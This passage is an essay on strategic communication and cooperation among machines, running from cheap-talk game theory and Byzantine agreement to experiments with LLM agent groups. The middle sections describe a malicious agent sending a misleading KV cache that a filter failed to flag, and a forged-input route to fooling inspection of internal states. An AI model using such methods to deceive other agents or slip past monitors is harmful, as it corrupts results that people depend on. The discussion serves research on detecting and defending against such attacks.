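Suppose the scout names a region of the track and the driller drills in the middle of it. If the ore lies exactly on the boundary between two regions, the scout must be indifferent between naming one and naming the other. Otherwise it would also name its favourite when the ore was slightly on the wrong side. Its ideal drilling point, a distance b east of the boundary, must therefore be halfway between the two places where the driller might drill. If the western region has length L and the eastern one has length R, those places are L/2 west of the boundary and R/2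 east of it. The point halfway between them is (R − L)/4 east of the boundary, so

(R − L)/4 = b, which is the same as R − L = 4b.

With b = 50 metres, each region has to be 200 metres longer than the one to its west. Three regions of about 133, 333 and 533 metres fill the track. Four won't fit, because the second, third and fourth would together need at least 200 + 400 + 600 = 1,200 metres.

In general, N regions fit only if these extra lengths add up to less than the whole track. If b is a fraction of the track's length, the condition is

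4b × (1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) < 1, which simplifies to 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Dean (2017) derives the same condition in *Cheap Talk*. When b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three regions and 1.2 for four, so the scout can send at most three distinct messages. For two regions the condition is 4b < 1, so if b is 0.25 or more, the scout can't tell the driller anything useful.

| Difference of interest | Most messages | Driller's average loss | Scout's average loss |
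|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0 | 0 |
| 10 metres | 7 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 50 metres | 3 | 1.59 | 1.84 |
| 100 metres | 2 | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| 250 metres | 1 | 8.33 | 14.58 |

The scout is also worse off because it can lie. If it could only tell the truth, a driller that trusted it would hit the ore every time, and the scout would lose just 0.25 for the 50 metres it didn't get, instead of 1.84. It would gain from this limit much as Hume's farmer gained from being prone to guilt.

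These figures are for the best outcome the two can sustain. As Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, they can always sustain another outcome, in which the driller ignores everything the scout says. The scout then has no reason to say anything meaningful, so the driller is right to ignore it.

### Penalties, costly signals and evidence

A penalty for lying can make exact reports believable. If the driller believes the scout, the scout gains 0.25 units by exaggerating by 50 metres. If half of all lies are detected, a fine of more than 0.5 units is enough to keep the scout honest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats communication with such penalties as a middle case between talk with no penalty for lying and evidence that nobody can fake.

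A penalty that grows with the size of the lie may still leave small lies worthwhile. Speakers may then exaggerate, as when job references call every candidate excellent, but readers can allow for this. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, mention a model in which listeners can still work out the exact truth if there is no upper limit on what the speaker might have to report.

Costly signals work differently, because even an honest speaker must use resources to send them. Suppose a machine claims to be good at mathematics, and being believed is worth 3 units of resources to it. It could prove its ability by solving a hard problem. If solving the problem takes a capable machine 1 unit and an incapable one 4, only the capable machine will do it.

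A speaker can also destroy something valuable, which economists call burning money. Burning a given amount is the same loss for every speaker, but some gain more than others from being believed, so the amount a speaker burns can still reveal what they know. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that burning money can let speakers convey more.

Burning resources to make reports credible can also be very wasteful. A trusted scout gains x − x² units by exaggerating by x hundred metres. To remove any gain from exaggerating, it would have to burn 1 unit for every 100 metres east that it reported. The driller could then believe exact reports, but the scout would burn 5 units on average to save the driller 1.59. The two machines would lose less in total if the scout used three vague messages instead.

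Getting the truth from the scout takes fewer resources if the scout has evidence. Suppose it has a rock sample that proves where the ore is, which it can hide but not fake. The driller can take silence to mean that the ore is at the western end of the track. A scout that has found ore anywhere else will then do better to show the sample. This works only if the driller knows that the scout has a sample, since otherwise an honest scout might be silent because it has nothing to show.

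The driller could also let the scout choose where to drill instead of asking it for information. The scout would drill 50 metres east of the ore, and the driller would lose 0.25 instead of 1.59. According to Wolitzky's notes, the driller does best by letting the scout choose any point up to 950 metres. The scout would choose a point beyond that limit only if it had found ore in the last 100 metres, and the driller's best guess for ore in that stretch is its middle, at 950 metres.

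Two biased advisers can sometimes provide accurate information together if their biases differ. Suppose the ore is in a field, and one scout wants the drill further east while another wants it further north. The driller can ask the first how far north the ore is and the second how far east, and neither gains by lying in its answer. But this can fail if the field has edges, because a false report about one direction may change which positions are possible in the other.

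### How people judge what they hear

The driller knows exactly what the scout wants, but people often have to guess at a speaker's motives. *Epistemic Vigilance*, a 2010 paper by Dan Sperber and six colleagues, argues that people have a set of abilities for judging what others tell them, because they depend too much on communication to distrust everyone but would be easy to exploit if they believed everything.

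People can judge a source's competence and goodwill, and even young children tend to prefer informants who have been right before. Listeners can also compare a message with what they already believe, and a speaker who expects doubt can offer reasons they can check.

A machine would need to make similar judgements. It could judge the source with a reputation system and check every new claim against everything in its memory. But a cheat can build a good record before it lies, so the machine would also have to work out what the source stood to gain.

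### Agreeing when some machines are faulty

Engineers often can't tell why a machine is sending false messages, but some of their methods work without knowing the cause. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease assume that a faulty machine may do anything, by accident or by design, and ask how many such machines a group can contain while the others still act together.

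"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes the machines as generals surrounding a city. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered. Every message arrives, and the receiver knows who sent it, but a traitor can lie about what another general said.

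Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and the first can't tell which. He has to attack because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who receives an order to retreat has to retreat, whatever the first one tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

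A commander and three lieutenants can cope with one traitor among them. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal and report his orders accurately, so they all have the same three versions and make the same choice.

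Tolerating more traitors requires larger groups and many more messages. More than two thirds of the generals must be loyal, so a group needs at least seven generals to tolerate two traitors and ten to tolerate three. Lamport and colleagues' method uses 9 messages for four generals, 156 for seven and 3,609 for ten.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the two-thirds requirement. A lieutenant can no longer invent an order, because he would need the commander's signature on it. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, see that he is a traitor, and fall back on a choice they agreed beforehand, such as retreating. Three generals can now cope with one traitor, and a similar method works for any number of traitors. Machines can check each signature with a short calculation.

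These methods make cheater detection less important. With four generals and unsigned messages, the loyal ones can act together without finding out who the traitor is. But they have to know roughly how many traitors there could be. A Sybil attack could push the number of traitors past the limit, and so could a single defect shared by many copies.

Agreement also doesn't make a claim true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their methods ensure only that every working processor uses the same value. If the scout tells four drillers the same lie, they will all agree on it. A signature would prove that the lie came from the scout, which might help in punishing the scout later, but the drillers would still drill in the wrong place.

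A group that wants the truth needs several independent sources and a way to agree on what they reported. If one of three radars is faulty, the middle reading still lies within the range of the two good ones. This protection disappears if two radars have the same fault, or if two scouts lie to get a drill moved in the same direction.

### Passing on internal states

All these methods deal with messages that the sender has composed. Millidge expects machines to share their internal states directly, and researchers have built simple versions of this. When a language model reads a text, it stores numbers about each piece, called a KV cache, and uses them as it writes. Normally, one agent writes a message and the next reads it and builds its own cache. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a system called LatentMAS in which the first agent hands over its whole cache, and the second continues as if it had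 done the reading itself. A survey, *Beyond tokens* (2026), covers 18 methods for sharing various kinds of internal states.

Sharing information is easiest between copies of the same model. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that different models generally need some way to translate each other's internal states. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested sharing with short passages and questions about them. One copy of a small model read the full passage, while another read a version with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered 18% of the questions correctly without help and 66.5% when given the full passage. After a little training, it did about as well as with the full passage by consulting the first copy's cached internal states alongside its own. But when the states came from a model of a different family, none of the methods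 they tried helped the receiver.

Other researchers have had more success connecting different models, so this is not a fixed limit. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) presents one way to translate between them. That paper and Deng and colleagues both say that current multi-agent systems still communicate in ordinary language. A successor made up of many different designs might also need a common language, at least between machines that had no translator.

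It can also be hard to tell whether the receiver is using the content of a hidden message, because a system might improve just from the trained component the researchers added to it. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving two agents one fact each and asking questions that required both. The receiver was right 80.8% of the time with the correct hidden message but only 46.8% with a message from a different question, so the content mattered. Deng and colleagues cite less encouraging results, including a controlled study in which hidden messages matched text but never beat it.

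*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested what happens when some agents are malicious. Several specialist agents each held part of the evidence for a question and sent a short written statement and their cache to a coordinator, which combined them. When all the specialists were honest, the coordinator answered 22 of 65 questions exactly right with caches as well as text, and 15 with text alone. This difference could be partly chance, though two other measurements also favoured caches. The caches took up about 279 megabytes per question.

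A malicious specialist could send a reasonable written statement together with a cache designed to mislead. In one test, an attacker with full access to the coordinator's model cut the number of right answers from 21 to 5, and a filter meant to catch abnormal caches flagged nothing. Checking the written statements didn't help either, because the harmful content was in the cache, which nobody could read.

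Brito and Baquero then added a cryptographic check that tied each cache to the specialist that sent it. The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 that were altered in transit. Like the generals' signatures, it identifies the sender but doesn't show that the message is true, so it can't catch a specialist that creates and properly authenticates a misleading cache.

### Whether more bandwidth removes the reason to lie

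Faster communication helps a team because its members can tell each other more. It also helps a group that has to exchange thousands of messages to reach agreement. But the scout and the driller were limited to three distinct messages even though sending messages took no resources. If the scout could write a 279-megabyte message however it liked, the driller would still learn only which of the three it stood for.

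A slightly worse connection can even help. An example from Blume and colleagues fits a scout that wants the drill 100 metres further east. The driller loses 3.08 units on average with a perfect connection, but can lose only 3.00 if one message in 126 turns into a random one. When the driller hears that the ore is far to the west, it has to allow for an error, so it drills a little further east. This is closer to where the scout wants the drill, so the scout has less reason to exaggerate when the ore really is in the west.

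Sharing an internal state could make a difference if the receiver could verify that the state was genuine. The state would then be more like the rock sample than like talk. Attestation or a proof of computation might show that a particular network had produced the state from a particular input.

But the input could be false. The scout could give a forged survey to a fresh copy of itself and send the driller that copy's internal state. The copy would sincerely believe the survey, so the driller could search every number in that state without finding any intention to deceive. People can do something similar by sending an honest messenger who doesn't know the truth. To detect this, the driller would also need evidence of where the survey came from, such as a signature from the instrument that made it.

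The driller might catch the forgery if it could watch and understand everything the scout computed. The scout would then be unable to lie, as Millidge imagines. But it would still want the drill 50 metres further east, so the two would have to bargain over where to put it. Only a change in their goals, such as a merger, would remove the disagreement.

The scout might welcome being watched, since its average loss would fall from 1.84 to 0.25 if the driller believed it. But a driller that could read all the scout's thoughts would also learn the worst deal the scout would accept. The scout would therefore have reason to let the driller inspect its survey records but keep its bargaining position private, and the driller would have to judge whether the scout was hiding anything else in the private part.

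## What groups of present AI agents do

Researchers can now put AI agents into a donation game or a simulated market and watch how they treat one another. Almost all the agents in recent experiments are built on language models, which makes the results hard to interpret. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of promises, grudges and gossip. If a group of these agents refuses to help cheats, it may be because any agents in their position would have to, or because they picked up the habit from people.

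A social capacity in AI agents is inherited if they have it because they learned from humans, and needed if they couldn't keep cooperating without it, whatever they had learned from. It can be both. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced the overall patterns of human cooperation in game experiments, without instructions to play particular kinds of people. Such human-like behaviour alone is only evidence of inheritance. Evidence of need could include cooperation collapsing when researchers remove a capacity, or the capacity appearing in agents that have never been exposed to human writing.

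### Settling on a convention

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of agents would agree on an arbitrary convention. Each group had 24 copies of one model. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered its last five meetings, but the researchers didn't tell it that it belonged to a group. For all four models tested, the groups settled on a single letter, and so did groups of up to 200 agents.

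In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models might just be repeating material about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked each whether it was reminiscent of any theory. Most models identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a move as the best choice after a match. Barrie and Törnberg point out that the same problem can arise with human participants, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

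In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models responded as if they were playing with a single partner. If every pair had stuck to its first match, as the models recommended, the group would have ended up with many letters instead of one. Some of the results were also too unusual to have come from a textbook. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they chose each about equally often in their first meeting, but the groups tended to settle on M. The researchers also added agents that always used the letter the group had rejected. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up from 2% to 67% of the group to change its convention. In a similar experiment with people, the figure was about 25%.

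So the groups probably weren't reproducing an outcome they had already learned, but individual agents could still have learned their habits from human text. Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

These habits don't have to come from people, though. Flint Ashery and colleagues compared the groups with a standard mathematical model whose agents do little more than remember words and keep the one that worked. These agents also settle on a convention, so doing so requires some memory but nothing specifically human. Neither player in the game has a reason to cheat, because both always want to match. The game is closer to choosing which side of the road to drive on than to the problem of Hume's farmers.

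### Grudges and taking turns

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models in 1,224 games of ten rounds each. Some of the games allowed cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators got 8 points each and two defectors got 5 each. If only one player defected, it got 10 and the other got nothing. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but if its partner defected even once, it never cooperated again, even when the partner was a simple program that cooperated in all nine remaining rounds.

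This behavior may not be a grudge, since a player trying only to maximize its points would do the same. Against this program, defecting for nine rounds earns 90 points, while cooperating earns 72. When told in advance that its partner would defect once and then always cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round.

GPT-4 didn't calculate carefully either. It played the last round like any other and didn't respond to changes in the chance of another round, although that chance helps determine whether cooperation is worthwhile. But it became more forgiving when the researchers mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. People do the same, so GPT-4 may have learned this from them, but forgiving a mistake can also be a sensible way to keep a willing partner.

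In another game, two players scored only when they chose the same option. One option gave the first player 10 points and the second 7, and the other option reversed those scores. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that gave it 10, even when its partner was a program that alternated, so they matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 got 50 points. Taking turns would have earned it 85. From the fifth round on, it could correctly predict the program's next move, but it didn't act on the prediction. When the researchers made it predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it started taking turns.

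Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play against GPT-4. People coordinated more often with the version that predicted their move before choosing its own, and they were more likely to think that version was human. Learning from human text had evidently given GPT-4 the ability to follow a partner's behaviour but not the human habit of taking turns.

### Generosity from one generation to the next

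Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment on reputation. Twelve copies of one model started with 10 units each. In every round, half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received double the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so none could return a favour directly. But the donor could see how much the recipient had given to its own last partner, and a little of what that partner had done before. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. Each run lasted ten generations.

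Only groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, and their generosity rose in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of at least 50% of its units in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs, while several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash became more generous before their giving collapsed.

The researchers also let donors punish a recipient by giving up units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's groups did better, although they used punishment in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. The threat alone may have been enough to improve their results, but these varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be chance. Gemini's groups used punishment in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Agents that can punish cheats evidently also need to be able to judge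 when to do so.

It is also unclear whether competition made Claude's groups more generous. Suppose each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and writes one that gives away 4 percentage points more. Half the group is new each time, so the average rises by 2 points per generation. By the tenth generation it would be 18 points higher, even if the researchers picked the survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes found that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. If Claude's training had made it lean towards generosity, its success would be weak evidence about which traits competition favours. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a condition without selection. Its agents also don't know the rules of their market, so they can't plan around them.

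GPT-4o ranked last for cooperation in 2024, but in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models, in groups of 12. Since models from the same company can differ this much, their generosity seems to depend heavily on how each was trained, which makes it a poor guide to successors in general.

Larger groups of agents did worse. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in three situations, including paying into a common fund and sharing a resource that overuse would destroy. The simulation assumed that people would copy the agents that earned the most. In all three, large groups ended up poor and mostly selfish. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two of the situations.

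Incentives can explain this without reference to human text. Suppose each unit paid into a fund grows to 1.5 units, which the group shares equally. The payer gets back 0.5 units in a group of three but only 0.015 in a group of a hundred. Hume's thousand neighbours had the same problem with their meadow. Any goodwill the models inherited from people did not solve it.

### Rules that make cheating unprofitable

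Hume's solution was government, and researchers have tested whether outside rules can also make AI agents cooperate. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues had six recent models play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without extra rules, all six defected throughout. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had already linked stronger reasoning to free-riding in games where players contribute to a common fund.

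Tewolde and colleagues then added four arrangements, one at a time. The models could play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's past behaviour, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the players sign a contract under which a lone defector must pay the cooperator 1.5. Then the payoffs to the first player are these:

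| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| First player defects | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve something similar by publicly promising to cooperate on behalf of both players if both use it, and to defect on behalf of a player who uses it alone. If one player uses the mediator, the other gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 by staying out.

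Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation through repeated play fell sharply when the models faced a variety of partners. Simulated competition, in which models that earned more became more common, increased cooperation under the added rules. In the large groups without such rules, competition reduced cooperation. This fits the earlier point that competition favours Hendrycks's selfish AIs only where cheating pays.

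The models mostly justified their choices by their own interests. If these explanations are accurate, the models were more like the calculator described earlier than like the friend, and they still cooperated. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that machines can cooperate without anything like honour. But the researchers supplied the contracts and enforced them perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show that machines would invent or maintain such rules themselves.

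### Gossip among selfish agents

A group with no contracts might rely on gossip. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a donation game in which no two agents met more than once and only the recipient saw whether the donor had helped. Each agent was told to pursue its own interests. A purely selfish donor had no reason to help, because only the recipient would ever know what it had done.

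Without gossip, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.1 never helped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time, and GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time. With gossip, each recipient could send the whole group a message about the donor, in one of five tones expressing different degrees of approval or disapproval. Gossip increased cooperation across the eight models tested, and the groups gradually shut out agents that kept cheating. Agents could check gossip against their own experience, which protected them from some false reports. Simply labelling agents as good or bad could not fully replace the messages.

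GPT-4o Mini helped even when there was no gossip and helping gained it nothing, so inheritance plausibly explains that behavior. But agents cooperated more when they could gossip, which is evidence that selfish agents in this situation need some way to spread information about cheats. Reasoning models responded most clearly to this difference, helping when a good reputation would benefit them later and refusing when it wouldn't. Zhu and colleagues therefore think these models are more sensitive to incentives, not simply less cooperative.

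However, the agents didn't invent gossip, because the researchers gave them a channel for it and told them which tones to use. Their skill at interpreting criticism could also come from human text. A shared ledger of who had helped whom might have worked as well in this game, so the result doesn't show that machines need gossip in its human form.

Agents in a market must compare offers as well as judge honesty. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by making a better offer. If real markets worked this way, competition would reward fast sellers even when slower ones were more honest.

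### AI agents meeting online

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at over two million. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of them over one month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities, and enforced those norms on others.

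*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers the site's first eight months, found many of the statistical patterns of human online communities, along with some differences. One possible difference is how unequally the agents distributed their attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more extreme concentration than in human social and economic systems.

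Norm enforcement among the agents on Moltbook is weak evidence for Millidge's view, even though no researcher told them to do it. Language models learn partly from discussion sites, so the agents already knew how people behave on them. Some of the behaviour may also have come directly from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Even without human interference, Moltbook would be weak evidence that agents need to enforce norms, because nobody has compared it with a similar site where they couldn't.

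### Agents that never learned from human writing

Researchers can avoid having a program inherit human behaviour from text by training it with reinforcement learning alone. The program tries different actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. It can start with no language and no examples of human behaviour.

Such programs don't easily learn to return favours. Suppose two of them play the repeated donation game, where helping takes c = 1 point from the helper and gives the partner b = 3, and both begin by acting at random. A random partner is as likely to help after being cheated as after being helped, so cheating scores 1 point more than helping in every round. Each program can learn to cheat before the other learns to retaliate, and after that neither gains by starting to help.

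Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, overcame this by making each program consider, as it learned, how its behaviour would affect what the other learned. Two such programs arrived at tit for tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while ordinary learners did not. Nobody had shown them the strategy, so this is much better evidence that reciprocity is useful to agents in general than anything on Moltbook. But the researchers had to build in the ability to anticipate another learner.

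Something like envy can also help. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, lowered some agents' scores whenever they were doing better or worse than others. This improved cooperation, partly because agents that lost points for falling behind punished those that took too much. The result supports Millidge's claim that envy can help keep a group cooperating. But the researchers copied the idea from human psychology, so these agents too got it from people, in this case through the researchers' design.

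Reputation is harder to learn because a good name helps only if others reward it, so agents have to agree on what earns one and how to treat those who have it. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anastassacos and colleagues found that simple learners often failed to reach such agreement and cooperated little. The researchers made cooperation more stable by adding some agents with fixed strategies and by rewarding agents for strategies that would do well against copies of themselves. In the donation game, for example, a helper that met its own copy would get 2, while a cheat would get nothing. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) re-examines whether agents can discover this kind of cooperation through training alone.

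These failures don't show that reputation is unnecessary, because the learners that failed to develop reputations mostly failed to cooperate as well. These programs were also very simple, and a successor might discover things they could not.

### Separating inheritance from need

GPT-4's forgiveness and the enforcement of norms on Moltbook could both be inherited from human examples, so neither shows that a different kind of machine would need them. The experiments with contracts and gossip are better evidence of need, because the same models behaved differently when researchers changed the rules. These experiments suggest that agents need some way to make cheating unprofitable, though machines might do this with different capacities from the ones people use. The learners that arrived at tit for tat come closest to showing that a particular strategy can arise without human examples.

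A cleaner experiment would compare agents that had learned from human writing with agents that hadn't. Some groups would live in a world where cheating could benefit the cheat, and others in a world where it never could. If agents in one of these groups started to keep track of cheats, the likely explanation would depend on the group:

| | Cheating can benefit the cheat | Cheating never benefits the cheat |
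|---|---|---|
| Agents that learned from human writing | Inherited, useful or both | Inherited |
| Agents that never saw human writing | Useful | Neither inherited nor useful against cheats |

The experiment would also need groups without selection, because otherwise researchers could mistake a general drift towards generosity for a result of competition. Barrie and Törnberg suggest using a completely new game, since models can recognise familiar ones even when researchers disguise the wording.

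A capacity can be useful without being necessary. To test whether agents need to keep track of cheats, the researchers would also have to stop some groups from doing so and see whether they still cooperated. They could give other groups contracts or let them inspect one another's code. If those groups cooperated just as well without remembering who had cheated, agents with such tools wouldn't need to keep track of cheats.

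The main obstacle is that agents trained without human writing are still too limited to read a contract or pass on a rumour. Comparing them with language models would therefore partly measure differences in general ability. Researchers could try training language models on text that left out promises, cheats and reputations, but these appear in so much law, fiction and history that a filter would probably miss some. Training several models on different amounts of text about these subjects, then letting them compete, might be more practical. If models that had seen very little of it still learned to track cheats, but only where cheating could benefit the cheat, inheritance from human writing would be a much less likely explanation.
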